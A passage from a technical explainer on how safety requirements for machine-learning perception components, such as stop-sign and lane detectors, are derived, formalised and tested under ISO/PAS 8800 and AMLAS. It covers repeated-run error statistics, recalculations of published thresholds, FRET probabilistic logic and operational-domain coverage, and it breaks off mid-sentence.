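The two models need different remedies. If the system runs B three times and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only if at least two runs fail:

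3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The same vote leaves A at 1%, because all three runs fail together. It would do nothing for B either if each run used the same seed. Nor can successive video images stand in for independent runs, because they resemble each other too closely.

B will fail on about 1% of runs wherever the car drives, but A's failure rate depends on how often the car meets the inputs that A gets wrong. If A misses people in wheelchairs, a car that regularly passes a rehabilitation clinic will miss far more than 1% of pedestrians, and it will miss the same people every day. However, a tester who finds one of A's failures can reproduce it, and developers can try to correct it.

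### Repeated runs in Humanity's First Exam

Real models make both kinds of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model did each task six times. From these runs, the paper estimated how often a model would get at least one of four tries right, and how often it would get all four right. If a model was right in five of the six runs, only a third of the possible sets of four runs are all correct. The table compares three of the paper's models with A and B. Its last column is the difference between the previous two columns, which is the probability that four runs include both right and wrong answers.

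| Model | One run right | At least one of four right | All four right | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Model B | 99% | almost 100% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles model A because it nearly always repeats its errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite shows both patterns. It consistently gets many tasks wrong, and its answers vary on many more.

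The tasks come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure was the share of families in which all 16 runs, four on each task, were right. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on this measure. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from tasks it got right in only some runs.

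These figures don't measure error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected tasks on which at least one model had failed. They also used the providers' default settings, so the variation may come from sampling, batching or both.

Testing several variants of a task matters as much as repeating each one. Among the 12 best models, most of the four-variant families with any failures had them on only one variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11 in 324. A tester who had used only those three, however often, would have concluded that the models could do this kind of task almost perfectly.

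## From a hazard to a requirement on the learned component

Every useful predictor makes errors, so a safety requirement on a learned component has to state how many errors are acceptable, of what kind and under which conditions. These limits have to follow from an analysis of the whole vehicle or aircraft, in steps that someone else can check. If developers instead chose limits that their model already meets, meeting them would show nothing about the hazard.

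### The procedure in ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

The car industry's guide to this work is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full International Standard. Clause 9 covers how to derive safety requirements for AI systems, including how to choose metrics and thresholds. Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), written for the British Standards Institution, lists the document's requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. The same detector illustrates AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the York method that Paterson and colleagues describe. Hawkins helped develop AMLAS, so the two accounts are not independent.

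The first two of AMLAS's six stages deal with requirements. In the first stage, safety engineers collect the safety requirements on the whole system and descriptions of its architecture and environment. From these they work out what the component must do. They must state this without mentioning machine learning, because the same requirements would apply to a component written in ordinary code.

In the second stage, engineers translate this into requirements that developers can use to build and test a model. At a minimum, they need a performance requirement, which sets a threshold on something measurable, and a robustness requirement, which lists the conditions under which the threshold must hold. They then check the translation by asking experts to review it or by simulating a system that meets the new requirements.

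ISO/PAS 8800 similarly requires engineers to trace each refined requirement to its origin, such as a requirement on the larger system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of poor performance, and to justify that the refined requirements are sufficient. Developers receive these requirements with a definition of the input space. They must tell the team responsible for the larger system if the component fails a requirement or meets it on only part of the input space.

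Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three responses to a failure found in testing: changing the component, rewriting the requirement, or revising the stated assumptions about the domain. Rewriting the requirement can allow the component to pass the test without making the car any safer. Narrowing the assumed domain helps only if the car stays out of the excluded conditions.

### The stop-sign example

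The stop-sign analysis begins with the number of signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which engineers could set by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car will meet on that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Pai starts in a similar way, from a fault tree that allows a taxiing aircraft to miss a sign on fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A car sees each stop sign in many frames, so the engineers also consider how many detections the decision software needs, and how far away the sign must be for the car to stop comfortably. Three requirements on the component result:

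- it detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres;
- where there is no stop sign, the probability that it reports one is below 1% per frame;
- it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement follows the wording of Paterson and colleagues. In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins surely means the same thing, but a reader could think this wording allows the component to report a false sign in 98% of frames.

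Neither text gives the permitted number of missed signs or the calculation that leads from it to 95%. This matters because the percentage counts frames and the hazard concerns signs. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector meets the requirement whether it misses every twentieth frame of every sign, in which case the car will probably stop each time, or misses one sign in twenty completely, in which case the car will drive through that sign. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the rest of the system has to filter most of them out.

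Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues then combine all three requirements into a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision be at least 0.90. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and the mean is taken over object types, of which there is only one here. The combined requirement is weaker than the first of the three. A detector that finds signs in 90% of frames with no false alarms, and misses them in the other 10%, has an average precision of 0.90 and passes, although it misses signs in twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows.

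The position requirement is also hard to translate, because the metric compares boxes in the image but the requirement is in metres. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a sign from its apparent size. A box 10% too wide and 10% too high would put a sign that is 80 metres away at about 73 metres, an error of 7 metres, yet its overlap with the true box would still be 0.83. Both texts ask developers to show that a box overlap that violates the precision limit also violates the distance limit. Safety depends on the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres violates the limit that developers test.

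The robustness requirement applies the same threshold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. In Hawkins's example, the selected model reached 0.90 only up to a haze setting of 0.5. If the domain includes thicker fog, developers must report limits like this one.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires every test case for an AI component to have pass/fail criteria. It refers testers to the methods in ISO 26262, including boundary value analysis. The requirement sets a distance limit, so testers can place one sign at 79 metres and another at 81. But the detector can miss the sign at 81 metres without violating the requirement, and it can also miss the one at 79, because the requirement allows a 5% miss rate. One frame can't show whether the detector meets a percentage, so the pass/fail criterion has to apply to a set of frames.

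Much of this may change, because ISO has listed the 2024 document as due for revision since February 2026. ISO abandoned two proposals for successors in the same PAS format, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Two companion projects began in June 2026. One applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, and the other is called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The 2024 edition remains the published text until the successors appear.

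### A requirement for a lane detector

In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that AMLAS gives no detailed guidance on how to structure requirements for learned components or trace them to their origin. Later the same year, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to structure and trace such requirements for a function that keeps a car centred in its lane. A trained model finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker computes the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

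The study starts with a conventional requirement: "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector SHALL output" the lane positions it has detected to the tracker. The requirement follows the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which gives engineers a few fixed patterns for combining a condition, a component and its response. It specifies where the data go, but a detector that places every marking two metres too far to the left still satisfies it, because those are the positions it detected. The requirement sets no limit on the size, frequency or duration of errors. It also leaves open whether "visible" means visible to a person or to the camera, and what the detector should do when the markings are not visible.

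Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with eight elements. With the figures from their study, it can be filled in like this:

| Element | Lane detector |
|---|---|
| Context | A partial operational domain, such as a dry motorway in sunlight |
| Condition | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | Lateral error of the left and right lane boundaries |
| Relation | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | 0.66 metres |
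| Number of inputs | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | Below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | Left for later work |

This is a large improvement because a tester now knows what to measure. The last element is still unclear, because Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the requirement must hold, for example at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement itself. These are different, since an engineer can be almost certain that a detector fails 10% of the time.

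Three more requirements cover other kinds of error. One excludes features shorter than 30 centimetres, which may be debris or scraps of worn paint. Another requires the detector to find the safety-critical markings reliably, and the last limits how long it may go without detecting any. According to the study, a false marking closer to the car than the real one is among the most dangerous errors, while one further away matters less, but the later precision requirement counts both equally.

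### Retracing the numbers

The study presents its requirements as a chain from the vehicle to the model. Readers can recalculate only some of the steps from the published text.

| Quantity | Value | Can a reader recalculate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the vehicle leaves the safe area | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Starting point |
| Share allocated to the lateral error | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | No, only the sources are named |
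| Limit on the lateral error | 0.66 m | No |
| Longest permitted run of larger errors | 143 frames | No |
| Longest permitted time without a detection | 0.94 s, or 94 frames | The two agree at 100 frames per second |
| Failure probability over 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
| Frames without a detection | At most 0.798 | Yes, if frames are independent |
| Errors per frame | At most 0.027 | Yes, but with "probabilities" above 1 |
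| Accuracy | At least 0.889 | No |
| Recall and precision | Above 0.910 and 0.995 | No, the stated limits give other values |
| Mean squared position error | Below 0.66 m | Copied from the lateral limit, with the wrong unit |

A car in the centre of the lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so a limit of 0.66 metres is plausible, but the study doesn't show how the limit was derived. The 0.94 seconds may be the time the car needs to move 0.66 metres sideways if it accelerates at 3 m/s² for the first half of the distance and decelerates at the same rate for the second, since 2 × √(0.66/3) ≈ 0.94. The study assumes a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² but doesn't give this calculation.

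At 100 frames per second, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. Taken literally, the requirement sets no upper limit on the error in that time, and a single good frame restarts the count.

The limits for the vehicle and for perception are probabilities per hour, but the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is per run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs, one after the other. If the detector failed with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each run, its probability of failure would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 150 times the limit for the whole vehicle.

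The limit on frames without a detection follows from requiring that 94 of them in a row be sufficiently unlikely:

p⁹⁴ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.798.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if each frame is independent of the one before. At 100 frames per second the car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so successive images are almost identical. Worn paint or glare that hides a marking in one frame will probably hide it in the next. A detector that reports nothing in almost four frames out of five would pass, even though one badly worn stretch of 29 metres, the distance covered in 94 frames, is enough to break the limit.

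This limit also counts true negatives, the frames in which the detector correctly reports no marking. Even a perfect detector could therefore meet it only on roads with no unmarked stretch longer than 29 metres.

For errors in general, Shahbeigi and colleagues take into account that failures persist. They assume that the failure probability grows by 5% with every frame. They don't print the formula, but multiplying the 143 growing probabilities reproduces their result:

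p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.027.

This gives the accuracy of 0.973. However, from the 76th frame on, the factors in this product are greater than 1, and the last is about 27, so they are not probabilities. If they stop growing at 1, the same model permits an error rate of 0.243. The limit depends almost entirely on what engineers assume about successive frames:

| Assumption | Highest permitted error rate | Lowest permitted accuracy |
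|---|---|---|
| Frames are independent | 0.862 | 0.138 |
| Failure probability grows by 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.243 | 0.757 |
| Failure probability grows by 5% per frame without limit, as in the study | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| Every error lasts for all 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

Engineers could measure on recorded drives how long errors usually last. The study cites no such measurement for its 5%.

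It then requires an accuracy of only 0.889, which permits four times as many errors as 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the derived value against protective measures elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but give no figures for either. Protective measures can justify a lower threshold, provided someone shows how many errors they catch. Validation results are a weaker reason. If they show only that the detector cannot reach 0.973, the developers should report that to the team responsible for the vehicle, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

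The recall and precision thresholds are supposed to follow from the limits of 0.798 and 0.027. Under the first limit, the detector reports a marking in at least 20.2% of frames. At exactly 20.2%, recall is 0.202/(0.202 + 0.027) = 0.882 if all the errors are misses, and precision is (0.202 − 0.027)/0.202 = 0.866 if they are all false detections. These are the lowest values the two limits allow, and neither matches the published threshold.

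The published thresholds are stricter, but they still don't keep errors below 2.7%. A detector that just meets the thresholds of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision is wrong in 9.4% of frames when every frame contains a marking. Its accuracy is then 0.906, and frames without markings can only raise it. The accuracy requirement of 0.889 is therefore redundant, because any detector that meets the other two thresholds also meets it.

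The final requirement sets a limit of 0.66 metres on a mean squared error, whose unit is square metres. If the limit means 0.66 m², the detector could place both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left and still meet it, because 0.8² is 0.64. The lane centre would then be off by 0.8 metres, more than the lateral limit allows. A limit of 0.44 m², the square of 0.66 metres, would be more consistent, although a detector could still meet it despite a long run of large errors if the average covers many images.

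Shahbeigi and colleagues also write that any reproducible failure found during validation requires repeating the safety process. For a deterministic detector, every wrong answer on a saved image is reproducible, so this rule would require 100% accuracy. They presumably mean patterns of failure, such as a detector never recognising one type of marking.

The full derivations were left to follow-up work, none of which seems to have appeared by December 2026. Until it does, other engineers can reuse the template but should not copy the thresholds.

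### Turning sentences into probabilistic logic

The lane template extends the one in FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Engineers write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and the tool translates them into logical formulas that other software can check. FRET could not express probabilities until Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added them in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*.

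A FRETISH sentence now has up to seven fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. One of their examples concerns a detector that warns of another vehicle or aircraft on the runway. With simplified variable names, it reads:

whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy detected

A tick is one time step. The tool builds the formula from the inside out. The timing and response become F≤10 detected, which means that "detected" is true at some point within ten steps. The probability field puts this inside P>0.9999[…]. The condition adds that it must hold at every time step with an incursion, which the logic writes as G, for "globally". A scope, such as "in take-off mode", would restrict the formula to part of the flight. The result is

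P≥1 [ G ( incursion ⇒ P>0.9999 [ F≤10 detected ] ) ].

The language of the formula is PCTL*, a logic for systems that can develop in several ways with different probabilities.

Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability so that it applies only to what happens after an incursion. They had considered putting it at the start of the sentence, where it would apply to the whole requirement. If an incursion occurred on one flight in 100,000, a detector that never reports anything would satisfy that version with a probability of 0.99999, because there is usually nothing to detect.

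The lane requirement can also be written in this form:

whenever markings_visible LaneDetector shall with probability > 0.9999999994 within 143 ticks satisfy error ≤ 0.66

If a tick is one frame, the error must return to 0.66 metres or less within 143 frames, and the probability applies starting from every frame with visible markings. The engineer has to decide this to write the sentence, and would notice that a limit per hour is a different requirement.

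Even specialists easily make mistakes when writing such formulas by hand. Mavridou and colleagues tested their translation on more than 7,000 randomly generated models, comparing the result of each formula with that of a separate program. They found that an early version imposed no constraint if a flight mode never ended. After corrections, the tool could express 313 of 370 probabilistic requirements from the literature and a public benchmark. Most of the others needed a feature that the older version of FRET also lacked, such as a time window that starts after time zero.

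The aerospace company RTX supplied 21 further requirements for a perception system that helps an aircraft taxi, take off and land by itself. The system combines estimates from conventional and learned sensors, and the learned ones can have detectors for unfamiliar input. FRET could express all 21, two of which involved no probability. Checking that the formulas meant what RTX intended took about 30 hours of discussion, or almost an hour and a half per requirement. RTX said that the tool makes this work accessible to engineers without much training in formal methods, but that conditions and modes are harder to understand than they look.

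The case also shows that a precise formula can contain the wrong requirement. For one runway requirement, the published English text requires detection "with probability greater than 0.99%", while the FRETISH version has 0.9999. RTX surely wanted the second, but FRET would have translated either. Another requirement is that the sensor output be accurate under ideal conditions, but its formula requires the estimate to equal the true value exactly. For a continuous quantity such as the distance to the edge of the runway, a learned estimator would practically never achieve this. An engineer has to add a tolerance, which FRET would allow.

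RTX checked the formulas against a probabilistic model of the aircraft system. Such a model needs error probabilities for the learned sensors and must represent how long their errors last. If it treats successive frames as independent, it will underestimate the probability of long failures, as the limit of 0.798 does for the lane detector.

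## Stating the preconditions and covering them with test data

Testers can use a precondition such as "a dry motorway in sunlight" only if they can tell whether an image meets it and can collect enough images that do. Practitioners struggle with both. In *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, many of them in driving and sensing. The interviewees lacked clear definitions of the context in which a model would operate and had no guidelines for measuring the variety of their data.

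### From the operating domain to a list of attributes

An ODD consists of attributes, such as weather, light and road type, and the values each may take. In their lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues describe how to turn an ODD into preconditions. Engineers mark each attribute as fixed or variable and keep those that affect the trained model. Road surface quality affects lane detection, for example, but outside temperature may not. They tag the attributes they leave out so that someone can later compare the tested conditions with the full ODD. Finally, they divide the remaining conditions into partial operational domains (PODs).

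Engineers can start the list from CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue of things that can go wrong in computer vision. It had 1,469 entries when Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae cited it in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019). For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes the domain through parameters of the data that a model will encounter, whereas the car industry usually starts from driving scenarios.

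The record of omitted attributes should give a reason for each omission, because relevance depends on the task and the equipment. Temperature, for example, has no obvious effect on painted lines, but extreme temperatures can degrade a camera's images. Engineers can use a simulation to help decide which attributes matter, by varying one at a time and comparing the error rates. This method misses attributes that matter only in combination. For instance, a wet road may be harmless by day but cause errors at night, when it reflects headlights.

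### A tree of partial operational domains

The York researchers draw each POD as a tree, with attributes as its nodes. The first, POD₀, might describe a road in sunshine. Engineers copy it and change "sun" to "rain" to get POD₁. They then merge the two into a tree with both "sun" and "rain" under "weather". They repeat this until the merged tree covers every part of the ODD that matters to the predictor, and attach each performance requirement to the PODs in which it applies.

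The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose engineers keep five attributes for a lane detector, with four values each:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit road at night, unlit road at night |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snowy, patched |
| Lane markings | Fresh, worn, partly covered, repainted |
| Camera lens | Clean, wet, dirty, scratched |

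This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A sixth attribute with four values would raise the number to 4,096.

The merged tree can make the PODs appear to cover more of these combinations than they do. If engineers start with one combination and change one attribute at a time, they need only 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 PODs before all 20 values appear in the tree. The tree then looks complete, even though the 1,008 combinations that differ from the starting point in two or more attributes are missing. The merge is exact in the sun and rain example only because the two PODs differ in a single attribute. Engineers should therefore keep the list of original PODs alongside the merged tree. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues more generally that complex domains need concepts beyond tree-like structures.

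Testers who cannot cover all 1,024 combinations can at least cover all pairs of values. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure of this kind called k-projection coverage, where k is the number of attributes considered together. With k = 2, the example has 10 pairs of attributes and 16 pairs of values for each, or 160 in total. The 16 PODs that vary one attribute at a time cover only 70 of them, but a better choice of 16 combinations covers all 160. The SMIRK team chose its system tests this way. Such a set can still miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wet, unlit road and a dirty lens.

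Engineers can also remove impossible combinations, but they should do so cautiously. A car can encounter rain on a dry road at the start of a shower or when leaving a tunnel, so engineers who deleted this pairing as impossible would wrongly remove 64 of the 1,024 combinations.

### The 2025 proposal for situation coverage

Situation coverage measures how many of the possible external situations a set of tests includes, much as code coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (July 2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues proposed using situation coverage to write requirements rather than to choose tests, and applied it to conditions that degrade a car's camera. This is a position paper without an experiment. They did not test a detector, and they only assumed the consultations with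 sensor engineers that the method requires, so the paper offers no evidence that the method finds more faults or makes a car safer.

The method has three stages. In the first, engineers list the factors that degrade the camera and give each a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". They keep factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and drop those that only change the frame rate or cause lost frames. They also note which factors tend to occur together. In the second stage, they list the possible combinations in a grid for each type of factor. In the third, each row of a grid becomes a context in which the performance requirement must hold.

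| Type of factor | Example | Number of factors | Situations in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 5 | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 3 | 12 |
| Interaction with the car | Distortion by the windscreen | 4 | 24 |

Combining factors only within each type keeps the grids to 252 situations in total, but none of these includes a scratched lens in low light. A single grid for all 22 factors would have about 80 million situations.

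Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues expect the links between factors to keep the grids small, but four of the five grids contain every possible combination. The exception is the usage grid, which has 108 of 144 possible rows, the number left if a vehicle impact always displaces the sensor. Other links had no visible effect. For example, the paper lists lens scratches as occurring together with obstructions, but the third row of the grid has a scratch without an obstruction. Keeping that row is sensible if the two merely tend to occur together, because engineers should not delete a combination just because it is unusual.

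Dropping lost frames is reasonable for a model that processes one image at a time, but not for the whole car, because a tracker that receives no images can't follow the lane. The team responsible for the larger system therefore has to handle lost frames and similar factors.

### Separate robustness requirements or qualified performance requirements

AMLAS keeps performance and robustness requirements separate. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the robustness requirement applies the threshold for average precision to a table of conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues argue that the two belong together, in one performance requirement that names the PODs in which it must hold.

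The two forms can mean the same thing, but an ambiguity is easier to overlook in the separate form. The AMLAS wording does not specify whether the detector must reach the threshold in every combination of conditions or only on average over all of them. Suppose that 95% of pedestrians in a test set appear in dry weather, where a detector finds 93% of them, and 5% appear in rain, where it finds 40%. Its overall recall is 90.4%, so it meets a 90% threshold for the whole set but fails a requirement that has rain as its own POD.

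Qualified requirements are better for this reason and because they let engineers set different limits for different situations. But they take more work. The AMLAS table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and each POD needs enough images to be assessed separately. Engineers will usually have to merge combinations into larger PODs, where poor performance on one group can go unnoticed, just as it can in the whole test set. A requirement that names a POD still needs a performance limit. The example pedestrian requirement from Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues names its POD but sets no limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

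### How a precondition can go wrong

A precondition may be impossible to observe in operation. The conventional lane requirement applies "when lane markings are visible". A person can judge this from the image in a test, but on the road only the lane detector looks for markings. If it reports none, the requirement applies only if there were visible markings that it missed. The rest of the car has no way to check this, so it can't determine whether to rely on the detector. Engineers can replace "visible" with conditions that other equipment can check, such as a map that shows a marked road, a rain sensor reading below a certain level and a minimum image brightness. These conditions will sometimes hold when the markings are worn away. The requirement then still applies, and the detector has to report that it can't find the lane.

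A precondition may also exclude the hard cases. Whenever it is false, the predictor satisfies the requirement no matter what it outputs, so developers can improve their results by narrowing the precondition. In SMIRK's data, limiting the requirement to pedestrians within 80 metres removes 4,045 of the detector's 4,255 misses. This is defensible because at SMIRK's top speed the car covers only 78 metres in the four seconds before a collision. The detector's recall is only 84% for pedestrians who are partly outside the image, but excluding them would not be defensible because they include people about to step in front of the car.

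The exclusion can be hard to spot when it is part of a definition. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues suggest calling a lens scratch "low" if perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. A requirement that applies only to low scratches is then nearly impossible to fail, because any scratch that causes a failure counts as high. Engineers should define the levels by something they can measure without running the predictor, such as the scratch's length or the share of the lens it covers.

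Finally, a precondition may leave out an attribute that later proves relevant. A description of the operating domain depends on human understanding of what varies (Ryan and McDermid, 2024), and a predictor may respond to something nobody thought to list, such as snow in the background of an animal photograph. One warning sign is a POD in which a predictor fails on some images and succeeds on others with the same listed attributes. Anything the failures have in common may be the missing attribute.

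The York procedure requires engineers to update the PODs and the requirements when this happens. The test data need updating too. Suppose a test set covers all 1,024 combinations in the lane example, and engineers then add an attribute with four values. There are now 4,096 combinations, and if every existing image has the same value of the new attribute, the test set covers only a quarter of them. To find out how many it covers, testers have to label every existing image for the new attribute, which is much easier if they kept the time, place and raw sensor data of each recording.

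### What a run-time check can detect

A monitor checks during operation whether the precondition still holds. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak describe systems that switch a learned component on or off depending on whether it is inside its ODD. Heyn and colleagues give an example in which the training data must have a minimum brightness, and a monitor raises an alarm if the average brightness of any camera image falls below that minimum.

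| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position and map | The car has left the permitted type of road | Worn markings on a permitted road |
| Average brightness | The whole image is too dark | A pedestrian in shadow beside bright headlights |
| Activation patterns in the network | An image that activates the network in a way the training data did not | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |

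Kuwajima and colleagues discuss the method in the last row, which records which artificial neurons respond to the training data and checks for new patterns during operation. It needs no list of attributes, so it may detect conditions that nobody anticipated. But an input's familiarity is not a reliable measure of its difficulty. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which also works without a list, rejected many images that the pedestrian detector would have got right.

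These checks don't show that the prediction is correct, because a monitor checks the contract's assumptions, and the predictor can break its guarantees even when all the assumptions hold. Sahu and Carlan therefore suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor but still lead to a failure. Testers have to count these inputs by running the monitor and the predictor together on labelled data. The car can't count them during operation because it has no labels.

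An alarm must also come early enough for the driver or the car to respond. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that developers now need functions that detect when a vehicle enters or leaves its operational design domain. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 31 metres per second covers 310 metres in that time. A monitor that raises the alarm only after fog has spoiled the image is too late, unless the car can slow down safely without the camera.

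People find some problems only when they review how a system is used. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that was in clinical use as well as in trials. Its deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. A check on the input would not have caught this, because the problem was not in the input.

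### Test data as the requirements specification

Once engineers have a list of PODs, they can use it to specify the data. Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements specification of a trained model, and the training data as part of its design specification. Developers usually collect one set of data and split it at random, so the test data have the same gaps as the training data. If the collection contains no snow, the test can't reveal that the model fails in snow. Under the proposal, the developer and the customer first agree on what the test data must contain, then collect them.

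Their example divides the environment into four cells, each with a specified share of the test data and its own accuracy targets.

| Environment | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine weather, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine weather, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

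This is a partial specification. It fixes the expected output for each test image and the error limits for each cell, but it leaves open what the model should output for any particular image outside the test set. Its advantage is that people can dispute it before anyone has trained a model. A reviewer might object that the targets allow more errors on pedestrians at night than by day, even though being hit by a car is no less dangerous after dark. Kuwajima and colleagues justify the difference by the larger number of vehicles at night. The example also has only two outputs, "pedestrian" and "vehicle". A detector can overlook a pedestrian altogether, so its specification would need a third, "nothing".

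The shares matter because they affect the overall error rate. Suppose a detector misses 1%, 2%, 4% and 10% of pedestrians in the four cells, in the order of the table, and that pedestrians are distributed like the test data. The overall miss rate is

0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

If rainy nights later account for 25% of pedestrians and fine days for only 25%, the same detector misses 4.15% of pedestrians. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore want developers to keep comparing the test data with the data the system receives in operation.

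### The four AMLAS criteria

AMLAS requires developers to specify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Paterson and colleagues apply all four to the stop-sign detector:

| Criterion | Example requirement | Problem or risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show only UK road signs | A different camera took the images, and it did so in Germany | Compare the cameras and remove images with non-UK signs |
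| Completeness | Samples represent every viable combination of the listed conditions | Too few images with heavy rain | Add synthetic images |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if part of it is hidden | Labellers make mistakes | Train them and check random samples |
| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Too few wildlife warnings and too many speed limits | Merge the rare signs into one class and use fewer speed limits |

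Some of these responses don't go far enough. With the German signs removed, the remaining images still show German roads, where cars drive on the right, so the signs will often be on the wrong side of the image. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the new classes but doesn't meet the requirement as written, which specifies equal numbers of each sign. A requirement on stop signs also doesn't clearly imply a need for equal numbers of every other sign.

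The accuracy rule directly affects the test results. If half of a sign is hidden, the correct box must still enclose the whole sign, so a detector that draws a perfect box around the visible half gets an overlap of 0.5, just enough to pass SMIRK's threshold. If slightly more of the sign is hidden, the same behaviour counts as an error.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a longer list of properties, including independence, which means that information from the training data must not leak into the test data. Randomly splitting the frames of one video recording puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Splitting by journey or by place avoids this.

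Balancing the test data seems to conflict with the proposal that it should match the operating environment, since rainy nights are rare. Paterson and colleagues exempt the verification data from balance and completeness, and say it should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Testers can use balanced data and still estimate the miss rate in the operating environment if they measure each POD separately and weight the results by how often each POD occurs. With equal numbers of pedestrians in the four cells above, the raw miss rate would be 4.25%, and weighting brings it back to 2.8%. Weighting works only if the images within each POD are a fair sample of it, so it can't correct for testers deliberately picking the hardest rainy nights.

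### Denser coverage where the risk is higher

EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD, but does not explain how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure and apply it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. Engineers group related parameters where possible, work out how the rest depend on each other, and remove combinations that are provably impossible or not critical. If they are unsure about a combination, they keep it. They then divide each parameter into ranges, called bins, which are narrower where the risk is higher. The coverage is

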